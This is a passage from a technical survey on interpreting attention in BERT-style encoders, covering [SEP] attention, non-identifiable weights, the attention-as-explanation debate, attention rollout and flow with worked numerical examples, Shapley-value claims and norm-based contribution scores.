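Much of the attention in BERT goes to tokens that belong to no word. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each with up to 128 tokens, two of them [SEP]. In layers 6 to 10, the two [SEP] tokens received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if it were spread evenly. In the deepest layers, full stops and commas also received a lot of attention.

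Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the layer 8 head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They doubt another possible explanation, that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other tokens to use, because in the heads that process [SEP], over 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].

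Clark and colleagues used gradients to test whether attention to [SEP] affects BERT's predictions. BERT was trained partly to predict hidden words, and they measured how much its error on that task would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small. Increasing or decreasing attention to [SEP] would therefore barely change the predictions, even though [SEP] has the largest weights.

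Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, used gradients to trace each head's output back to the input tokens. They found that [SEP] does store general context, which heads in the middle layers pick up by attending to it. This differs from Clark and colleagues' finding, but the two can both be true. Pascual and colleagues scaled the contributions to each head's output to add up to 1, so their scores show where the output came from but not whether it had much effect. Clark and colleagues measured the effect, though only on predicting hidden words. A fine-tuned classifier or a sentence embedding might use [SEP] differently.

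Deleting the special tokens and rescaling the other weights makes the picture cleaner but can give most influence to the heads that do least. Take two invented heads, both read from [CLS]:

| | Special tokens | her | ailments | vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average the heads, then rescale | removed | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
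| Rescale each head, then average | removed | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

If Head A is idling, its small preference for "her" means little, but rescaling each head separately multiplies that preference by ten and ranks "her" first. Averaging the heads before rescaling avoids this error. However, if [SEP] does hold information about the words, deleting it discards that information without crediting the words it came from. Deleting special tokens also leaves the attention on full stops and commas, and some of that may be idle too.

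### Why a weight is not a contribution

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so the size of the token's contribution depends on both. A weight of 0.5 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, which is four times as large with a fifth of the attention. Norm-based scores correct for this by including the length of the vector.

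A second problem is that a position in an upper layer mixes information from several words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this mixing goes in BERT-base. They calculated the gradient of every vector inside the model with respect to each input token and used the size of the gradient as that token's share of the contribution. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases. High attention to the position of "vanished" in layer 12 may therefore reflect what that position has absorbed from the other words.

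However, a position's vector can usually still be matched to the input token it started from, even in the last layer. Brunner and colleagues also tested this property, called token identifiability, by training a linear map to turn a layer's vectors back into input vectors, then picking the closest token in the same sentence by cosine distance. In the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so a vector only had to keep enough information to distinguish its original token from a few dozen others. The result supports labelling a position with its original word, but it doesn't justify attributing all the attention the position receives to that word.

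Pascual and colleagues compared each head's attention weights with gradient-based contributions to its output, using 1,800 examples of up to 64 tokens. For contributions from the vectors entering the same layer, the correlation was above 0.85 for 90% of heads. For contributions from the original input tokens, it was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

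Every choice of layer is therefore a compromise. In the first layer, each position still holds a single token, so the weights refer to input tokens, but eleven more layers follow. The last layer is closest to the embedding, but its weights refer to vectors that already mix information from many tokens. The weights in its [CLS] row may also differ little between words. Clark and colleagues found that in BERT without fine-tuning, attention from [CLS] in the last layer had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens.

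### Different weights, same output

In longer texts, a head can produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose value vectors had only one entry and three tokens had the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a weighted average of 2. A picture of the weights would highlight the middle token in the first case and the outer two in the second, but the rest of the model would receive the same number.

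Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens in any head once the text is long enough. Let $T$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the head's value vectors after multiplication by its part of $W_O$. If $\alpha$ is a token's row of weights, the head contributes $\alpha T$. The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, the length of a value vector, which is 64 in BERT-base. When $n$ is greater than 64, there are therefore non-zero rows $\delta$ with $\delta T = 0$, and adding one to the weights changes nothing:

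$$(\alpha + \delta) T = \alpha T$$

The new weights must also add up to 1, so the entries of $\delta$ must add up to 0. With this added condition, a nonzero $\delta$ always exists if $n$ is greater than 65. The new weights must not be negative either, but softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough $\delta$ keeps them positive. For a text of 512 tokens, the weights can shift in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Brunner and colleagues describe such weights as not identifiable.

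Their remedy is effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output:

$$\alpha^{\perp} = \alpha - \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(\alpha)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the left null space of $T$, the set of all row vectors $\delta$ with $\delta T = 0$, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ gives the part of $\alpha$ that lies in it. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights become roughly (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they aren't shares of attention.

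On the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used, effective attention lacked raw attention's peak at [SEP] in the middle layers and its sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This fits the no-op reading. But effective attention was identical to raw attention in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, so it would not remove a peak at [SEP] in "her ailments vanished". It also corrects each head separately and doesn't undo the mixing from earlier layers.

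Even if alternative weights exist, the model may not have been able to produce them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues studied only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them from queries and keys. Taking that step into account, the paper finds that identifiability depends heavily on the length of the key vectors and proposes making them shorter.

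### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already debated alternative attention weights in older, recurrent models, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. The main models in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and the model made its prediction from the average.

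Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with gradients was about 0.4 on short film-review sentences, but only about 0.1 on a task of sorting hockey posts from baseball posts. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much more than either did with attention.

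Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that prediction by 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found alternative weights that barely changed the prediction. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words strongly indicate a positive case and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

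Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the most important inputs to the attention layer itself, whatever happened before it. They set weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in most cases neither changed the class. They then removed weights in order, ranked by size or by gradient, until the class changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by size did.

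Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false. And on some of the tasks, attention hardly mattered, so we can learn little about it by shuffling the weights there. On a news task, for example, forcing the model to weight all words equally lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

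In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a BiLSTM's learned attention weights carried useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network's F1 score was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with the BiLSTM's weights. They also trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights. But the simpler network usually performed poorly when given weights from these models, with an F1 score of 0.50 on the diabetes task.

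So the weights in these models were not arbitrary, but they gave only one possible explanation of the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may offer plausible explanations, but that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

### What carries over to a multi-layer encoder

Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently from the models they tested, so their numbers and those of Jain and Wallace don't transfer directly to BERT. But the likely cause of the poor results, mixing between words before the attention layer, also applies to BERT. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. Serrano and Smith found that without any mixing before the attention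 layer, attention ranked inputs about as well as gradients or better. BERT mixes words in every layer, and measurements by Pascual and colleagues show the same loss of agreement as the mixing builds up.

In BERT, a word could also receive no attention from [CLS] in the last layer and still have a large effect on the embedding. The [CLS] vector reaches that layer with information from eleven earlier layers, and the residual connection carries that information past the last attention step. The recurrent models didn't have this problem, because everything the classifier received had passed through a single weighted average.

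The argument about alternative weights also applies to BERT, and so does the main objection to it. Brunner and colleagues prove that in long texts, different weights can give an individual head exactly the same output, and Pascual and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated a transformer's attention with only a small loss of performance. But BERT's weights also come from trained queries and keys, so an alternative that no trained model would compute is weak evidence against them. The mixing and the residual path are stronger reasons to doubt raw attention in BERT because they apply to the weights the model actually computes.

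Raw attention also does poorly on plausibility in the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested. Experts had marked the words that made each sentence biased, and the score measured how often a marked token ranked above an unmarked one. Across BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, in two sizes each, last-layer attention from [CLS] averaged between 0.47 and 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Extra training that rewarded attention to the marked words raised the score for both RoBERTa models but lowered it for both BERT models. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gave between 0.58 and 0.69 without the extra training. The test is hard because only about 1.7 tokens were marked per biased sentence, but a user who wants to highlight the words an expert would pick can't rely on the raw weights.

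### Studying single heads

Attention weights are much better evidence about what a head does with the vectors it receives. Attention is the only operation inside a head that moves information between positions, and the high correlations within a layer confirm that the weights describe that movement well. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) notes that people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models despite the dispute.

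Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token. Pascual and colleagues averaged attention over many examples and found that heads in early layers attend mostly to earlier tokens and heads in later layers mostly to later ones. They found the same trend in German and Arabic versions of BERT.

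Other heads follow grammar or meaning. One head in layer 8 linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a rule that always picked a word at a fixed distance. A head in layer 5 linked mentions of the same person or thing, such as a name and a later pronoun, with 65% accuracy, compared with 69% for a simple rule-based system. No single head captured grammar as a whole. The best one found the right grammatical link for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for the fixed-distance rule.

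Such comparisons matter because a picture of one sentence can easily mislead. The best head for linking a noun to the noun it modifies, as in "stock market", was right 70.4% of the time, but always choosing the next word was right 70.2% of the time. In a BertViz picture, this head would still look as if it had learned the grammatical relation.

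## Combining attention across layers with rollout and flow

Each vector in BERT's upper layers mixes information from several tokens, so the attention weights there don't reliably show how important individual words are. One remedy is to trace the weights back through the lower layers to the input tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to do this using only attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow between the final [CLS] vector and each input token.

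### Deriving rollout

Begin by averaging the heads of each layer. Let $W^{(\ell)}$ be the resulting $n \times n$ matrix for layer $\ell$, with entries

$$W_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{h}$$

This $W$ holds attention weights, not learned parameters, and each of its rows sums to 1. Now stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. If attention did nothing except average these vectors, the residual connection would make the layer's output $X + WX = (I + W)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $I + W$ sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

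$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\, W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\, I$$

Each position now takes half of its new vector from its own old vector and half from the positions it attends to. Applying the layers one after another gives the rollout matrix:

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s final vector that rollout assigns to input token $j$. The token scores are the [CLS] row of $R$ for [CLS] pooling, or the average of all its rows for mean pooling. A word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, taken after rollout because merging tokens earlier loses information.

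The matrix product can also be read as a sum over paths. A path starts at position $i$ in the last layer, moves to some position in the layer below, and continues down to input token $j$. Its weight is the product of the entries of $A$ along the way, and $R_{ij}$ is the sum of the weights of all such paths. For the seven tokens of "her ailments vanished" and 12 layers, there are about two billion paths from [CLS] to each token, but matrix multiplication sums their weights without listing the paths.

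The last layer's matrix must be on the left of the product, because each layer acts on the output of the one below. Chen and colleagues print the product with layer 1 on the left and then read the [CLS] row, which would start the paths from the first layer's attention instead of the last layer's. Their code may still multiply in the right order. Taking the [CLS] row of $A^{(L)}$, multiplying it by $A^{(L-1)}$, and continuing down to $A^{(1)}$ avoids this error.

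### A two-layer example

Suppose a model has two layers and its input tokens are [CLS], a and b. The attention weights below are invented. The rows for a and b in layer 2 don't matter, because the model uses only the [CLS] vector from that layer.

| Attention from | Raw weights to ([CLS], a, b) | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] in layer 2 | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) |
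| [CLS] in layer 1 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| a in layer 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.55, 0.40) |
| b in layer 1 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |

The [CLS] row of the rollout matrix is a weighted average of the three corrected layer 1 rows:

$$0.60\,(0.60, 0.30, 0.10) + 0.35\,(0.05, 0.55, 0.40) + 0.05\,(0.10, 0.10, 0.80) = (0.3825,\ 0.3775,\ 0.24)$$

In layer 2, the raw attention weight from [CLS] to a is seven times its weight to b. Rollout reduces this ratio to about 1.6 to 1. The main reason is that a attended mostly to b in layer 1, so some of the attention that [CLS] gives to position a in layer 2 goes to information from b.

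The ranking also depends on how much weight the residual connection gets. If attention has a share $\lambda$ in each layer and the identity matrix has $1 - \lambda$, the scores are

$$r_a = 1.3\lambda - 1.09\lambda^2, \qquad r_b = 0.3\lambda + 0.36\lambda^2$$

Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the scores above. Token b overtakes a once $\lambda$ passes 0.69, and it leads by 0.66 to 0.21 without any residual connection. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines which token ranks first. Choosing 0.5 treats $W$ and $I$ as contributing equally, but in a real layer the balance depends on the lengths of the vectors $x_i$ and $a_i$, which can differ between layers and tokens.

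### What the calculation leaves out

Averaging the heads gives a head that contributes little as much influence as one that contributes a lot. Abnar and Zuidema describe a variant for studying a single head, which uses that head's weights in the layer of interest and the combined weights of all heads in the layers below. They don't trace one head separately through the whole model, because the model mixes the outputs of different heads after every attention step.

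Like raw attention, rollout also leaves out the value vectors, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. Running rollout over matrices that include value vectors and normalisation partly fixes this problem.

Rollout has two further limitations, even if the mixing shares are right. First, every entry of $R$ is positive or zero, so a word that lowers a class score looks the same as one that raises it. Second, the calculation doesn't depend on a particular class or comparison document, so a classifier's rollout scores are the same for every class, and a search query's scores are the same whichever document it is compared with. The scores can suggest which tokens contributed to the embedding, but not why it is close to another embedding. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because approximating information flow with attention weights involves many simplifications.

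### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same corrected weights as capacities, which are upper limits on how much can pass between two positions in neighbouring layers. Whatever enters an intermediate position must also leave it. A token's score is the maximum flow, the largest total amount that can pass between the final [CLS] position and that input token under these constraints.

A single path can carry no more than its smallest capacity, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. The example has three paths to each token, one through each middle position:

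| Path through | Weights to a | Product | Minimum | Weights to b | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| a | 0.35, 0.55 | 0.1925 | 0.35 | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.3775 | 0.70 | | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Maximum flow gives 0.70 for a and 0.50 for b, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Adding each path's minimum capacity works here because the three paths to a token share no connections. With more layers, paths overlap and must share capacity, so finding the maximum requires a dedicated algorithm. The scores are also not fractions of a whole, since the [CLS] input gets 0.70 too and the three scores add up to 1.90.

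Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow spreads its scores over a set of heavily attended tokens, while rollout is more focused. Two limits on flow help explain this. A token's score cannot exceed the total capacity leaving [CLS] in the last layer, which is 1, or the total capacity leading to the token in layer 1. The second limit averages exactly 1 over all tokens, so in a deep model several tokens can score close to the maximum at once.

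Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as $O(L n^2)$ for rollout and $O(L^2 n^4)$ for flow. The rollout figure matches the row-by-row procedure above, but building the whole matrix $R$ by ordinary matrix multiplication takes about $n$ times as long. For 512 tokens in BERT-base, the two expressions come to about 3 million and 10 trillion, though such bounds only show how computation grows. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. To save time, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the network by skipping or averaging layers, or by grouping tokens such as "predict" and "ed" into one, although this changes the scores.

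### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where the important word is usually known. The model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small encoder with six layers, eight heads and 128-dimensional vectors. It was right 96% of the time.

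For comparison, they computed blank-out scores by replacing tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also computed gradients with respect to the input. The table gives average Spearman rank correlations, taken over 2,000 sentences for the small model. The last column is for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tested on 100 sentences.

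| Method | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 | DistilBERT, gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the last layer of the small model, rollout and flow agree with blank-out scores much better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer has a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out scores, and its correlation with gradients is almost the same as rollout's after six layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show a large gain over raw attention in general, and someone using this model could have used first-layer attention instead of multiplying attention matrices across layers.

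The layer 1 results are also odd because the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout. Rollout in that layer is just raw attention with the residual connection added. For the [CLS] row, this halves the weight of every other token and raises the weight of [CLS] itself, so the order of the other tokens can't change. The correlation probably falls because the comparison includes [CLS], which jumps up the ranking. In a sentence of ten tokens, moving one token from last place to first is enough to lower a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.45. Removing the special tokens before ranking would avoid this effect when repeating the test on words.

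On DistilBERT, all three methods correlate only weakly with gradients. The correlations vary between sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an average over 100 sentences has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between 0.13 and 0.14 is too small to be meaningful given this error, and the lead over raw attention is small even if it is real.

Part of the drop from 0.71 to 0.13 comes from using a different measure of importance, since Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout on DistilBERT only with gradients. On the small model, rollout's correlation with gradients was 0.54, so the drop on the same measure is from 0.54 to 0.13. The tasks also differ, because verb number often depends on a single noun, while sentiment can depend on many words. In addition, the small model learned only one task, whereas DistilBERT retains attention patterns from general pretraining, possibly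 including attention to [SEP] that has little effect on the output. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the DistilBERT result is closer to how people use encoders.

Later comparisons gave mixed results. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) found that rollout on a sentiment classifier often highlighted [CLS], punctuation and common function words, while Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". This suggests that Integrated Gradients gave more plausible explanations, but it doesn't show which method was more faithful to the model. Chen and colleagues compared several methods, including rollout, against experts' markings and found that none was consistently best.

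*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared rollout with last-layer attention in an image classifier, using a deletion test that removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first and tracks how fast the prediction falls. Rollout scored 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367, where lower is better. On a second dataset, rollout again beat last-layer attention, but RISE, which hides random parts of the image, beat both.

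### Why rollout rows become alike

Each multiplication averages rows of the matrix below it, and repeated averaging makes things more similar. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, apply a classical theory of such products to rollout. They measure how different the rows of a matrix $P$ are with the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_{j} \left| P_{ij} - P_{kj} \right|$$

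It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when some two rows have no overlap. They prove that the absolute differences between any row of $R$ and the average row add up to at most $2\kappa(R)(n-1)/n$. When $\kappa(R)$ is small, $R$ is therefore close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is the same. They also derive a limit from the individual layers:

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1 + \kappa(W^{(\ell)})}{2}$$

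If $\kappa(W)$ were 0.6 in each of 12 layers, $\kappa(R)$ could be at most 0.07. At 0.9 per layer, the limit would be 0.54, which constrains $\kappa(R)$ only weakly.

Biccari and colleagues then measured the coefficient in models that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token per variable. It fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. At that point the rollout scores no longer depend on which output position they are supposed to explain. If the same happened in a text encoder, the [CLS] row would show how much attention each token receives from all positions, and [CLS] pooling and mean pooling would give practically the same scores.

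$\kappa$ is 0 when all rows are identical, whether they spread evenly over the tokens or all point to a single token. Biccari and colleagues found uneven profiles in their trained models and nearly even ones in models with random parameters. They do not claim that $\kappa$ must shrink with depth in every model, that training causes the shrinking, or that the profile shows which variables matter for the prediction. In their main dataset, rollout shared between half and about three quarters of its top six variables with a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, but the correlation between the full rankings was close to zero.

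Rola (2026) examined how tight the limit is in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*. For a single layer, the limit is exact only if, in some pair of tokens whose rows differ the most, each token attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. Layer 1 of the worked example fails this condition because [CLS] gives token a a weight of 0.6, while a gives itself only 0.1. The limit there is 0.8, and the true coefficient is 0.7. Rola tested the condition on RoBERTa, counting each layer on each text as one case. It held in 99.7% of cases when the matrices included only word tokens, but in only 89.7% when they also included special tokens.

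Multiplying the layers' limits greatly overstates the differences that remain in the product, even when the limit is exact for nearly every layer. In DINOv2, a family of image encoders, Rola found average limits five to thirty times higher than the coefficient of the averaged rollout. For the largest version, with 24 layers, that coefficient was 0.0022. The vectors for different image patches must remain distinct, because people use them for tasks such as estimating the depth of each part of a picture. If attention mixed tokens the way rollout describes, these vectors would be nearly the same, so Rola concludes that the parts missing from rollout must keep them apart. Most of BERT's last-layer vectors can still be matched to their input tokens, which is a similar reason to doubt rollout's description of mixing.

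### Concentration on a few tokens

In BERT-type models, the common profile tends to give more weight to tokens that carry little content. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plotted rollout matrices for BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA (another encoder) and several larger language models in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*. Nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, and the pattern looked much the same for different texts. They attribute this to attention sinks, tokens that receive leftover attention because softmax forces the weights to add up to 1.

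A simplified calculation shows how quickly [SEP] can dominate rollout. Suppose that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, where [SEP] receives most of the attention, every other token gives it exactly half, and [SEP] attends only to itself. After halving for the residual connection, each of the five layers moves a quarter of the remaining weight to [SEP]. This leaves only $0.75^5$, or 24%, for all other tokens, so [SEP] collects at least 76% of the [CLS] row. Rollout would then give most of the credit to attention that, by Clark and colleagues' gradient test, has almost no effect on the model's output.

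Liang and colleagues locate the problem in paths with many attention steps. Expanding the product of the matrices separates paths by how many times they pass through attention rather than the residual connection:

$$R = \frac{1}{2^L} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \binom{L}{k} M_k$$

Here $M_k$ is the average of all products of $k$ different layers' attention matrices, taken in order, so $M_1$ is the average of the layers' attention matrices. In a 12-layer model, paths with four to eight attention steps get 85% of rollout's total weight, and paths with two steps or fewer get 2%. If information moves between tokens only a few times, rollout gives most of its weight to paths that are too long. In the worked example, $M_1$ favours a by 0.65 to 0.15 and $M_2$ favours b by 0.66 to 0.21, so changing the weight on longer paths could reverse the ranking.

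To test how much the matrices reveal about a text, Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise which of 1,000 sentences a matrix came from. They trained it on matrices from BERT and RoBERTa and tested it on matrices from ELECTRA-base, after a step that removed extreme values. It was right 13.6% of the time with rollout and 95.2% with $M_1$. This measures how distinctive the patterns are and how similar they are between models, not whether they show important words. But a score that barely changes from text to text is unlikely to show what mattered in any one of them.

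Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also suspect that adding up all paths accumulates many weak signals. They tested Llama 3.1-8B, a text-generating model, on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. Rollout scored 0.147 on a measure of how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens, compared with 0.113 for random scoring and 0.565 for a gradient-based method. The result applies only loosely to encoders, because tokens in a text-generating model can attend only to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that this restriction biases rollout and flow towards the start of the text unless users correct for it.

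### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among players who produce it together. Each player gets the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join. It is the only division that meets certain fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never adds anything. SHAP uses the same idea with the model's output as the payoff.

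In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, the players are the tokens in one layer, and the payoff for a group of tokens is the total flow through the network when only those tokens may carry flow. They argue that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others, because tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other. Each token would then add the same amount to any group it joins, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

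Metzger and colleagues point out that this step fails because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the worked example, with the [CLS] input blocked, a alone can carry 0.70 and b alone 0.50, but together they can carry only 0.80 because both rely on the connection from [CLS] to position a in layer 2. Token a adds 0.70 if it joins first and 0.30 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.50. Token b adds 0.50 if first and 0.10 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. These values differ from the flow scores of 0.70 and 0.50.

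One could instead calculate a single maximum flow for all tokens at once and define each token's contribution as the amount it carries. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state in their proof that the flow is calculated only once. But Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that such a flow often has more than one solution. In the example, the maximum total for all three inputs is 1, and a can carry anything from 0 to 0.70 of it without changing that total. Shapley values are unique for a given game, so an arbitrary choice among these solutions can't supply them. Abnar and Zuidema's scores avoid this ambiguity because they come from a separate calculation for each token, and the size of a maximum flow is unique even when several routes achieve it.

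Metzger and colleagues restore the connection between attention flow and Shapley values by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate maximum flows. Each flow score is then a Shapley value, but they acknowledge that this is trivial. Any list of numbers, including raw attention weights, becomes a list of Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' numbers, so calling flow scores Shapley values is no evidence that they are faithful.

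Azarkhalili and Libbrecht repair the single calculation by adding a penalty term that selects one solution, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. These values still divide up an amount of flow through a graph, not the embedding or a class score. A token that adds nothing to the flow gets a score of zero, but removing it could still change the embedding. Their more practical change is to let the capacities be gradients of the model's output with respect to the attention weights, or those gradients multiplied by the weights, with negative values set to zero. This ties the scores to the model's output but requires a backward pass. One of these variants beat the other methods in most of their tests on text classification.

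## Adding value vectors, residual connections and normalisation to attention

Rollout and attention flow use attention weights and add only a fixed assumption about the residual connection. Several later methods replace the weights with scores that also reflect the vectors being weighted. Apart from its feed-forward network, an encoder layer mostly adds and rescales vectors, so its output is a sum of one vector per input token and some constant terms. These methods treat each token's vector as that token's contribution.

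### The length of the weighted value vector

Let $W_O^h$ be the part of $W_O$ that applies to head $h$. Reordering the sums in the attention formula gives

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{i \leftarrow j} + b_O, \qquad a_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^h\, v_j^h W_O^h$$

The vector $a_{i \leftarrow j}$ is everything that position $i$ receives from position $j$ in this attention step. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed using this vector's length, $\lVert a_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$, as the score. In a single head, this is the attention weight times the length of $v_j^h W_O^h$. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a score of 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 gives 0.40. For a whole layer, the heads' vectors have to be added before measuring the length, because they can cancel out.

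Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base, using the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. In the head where lengths varied most, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors. It was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. When weights were multiplied by lengths, [SEP] contributed little despite its large weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing.

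Rare words also had longer vectors. A word's frequency rank (1 is the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its attention weight. Norm-based scores will therefore tend to favour rare words. This tendency comes from the model itself, unlike the advantage that summing gives to words with many pieces.

### The residual connection and the first normalisation

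Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the actual balance. Let $y_i = x_i + a_i$ be the vector that enters the first normalisation. The residual connection adds $x_i$ to what position $i$ contributes to itself:

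$$y_{i \leftarrow j} = a_{i \leftarrow j} + [i = j]\, x_i$$

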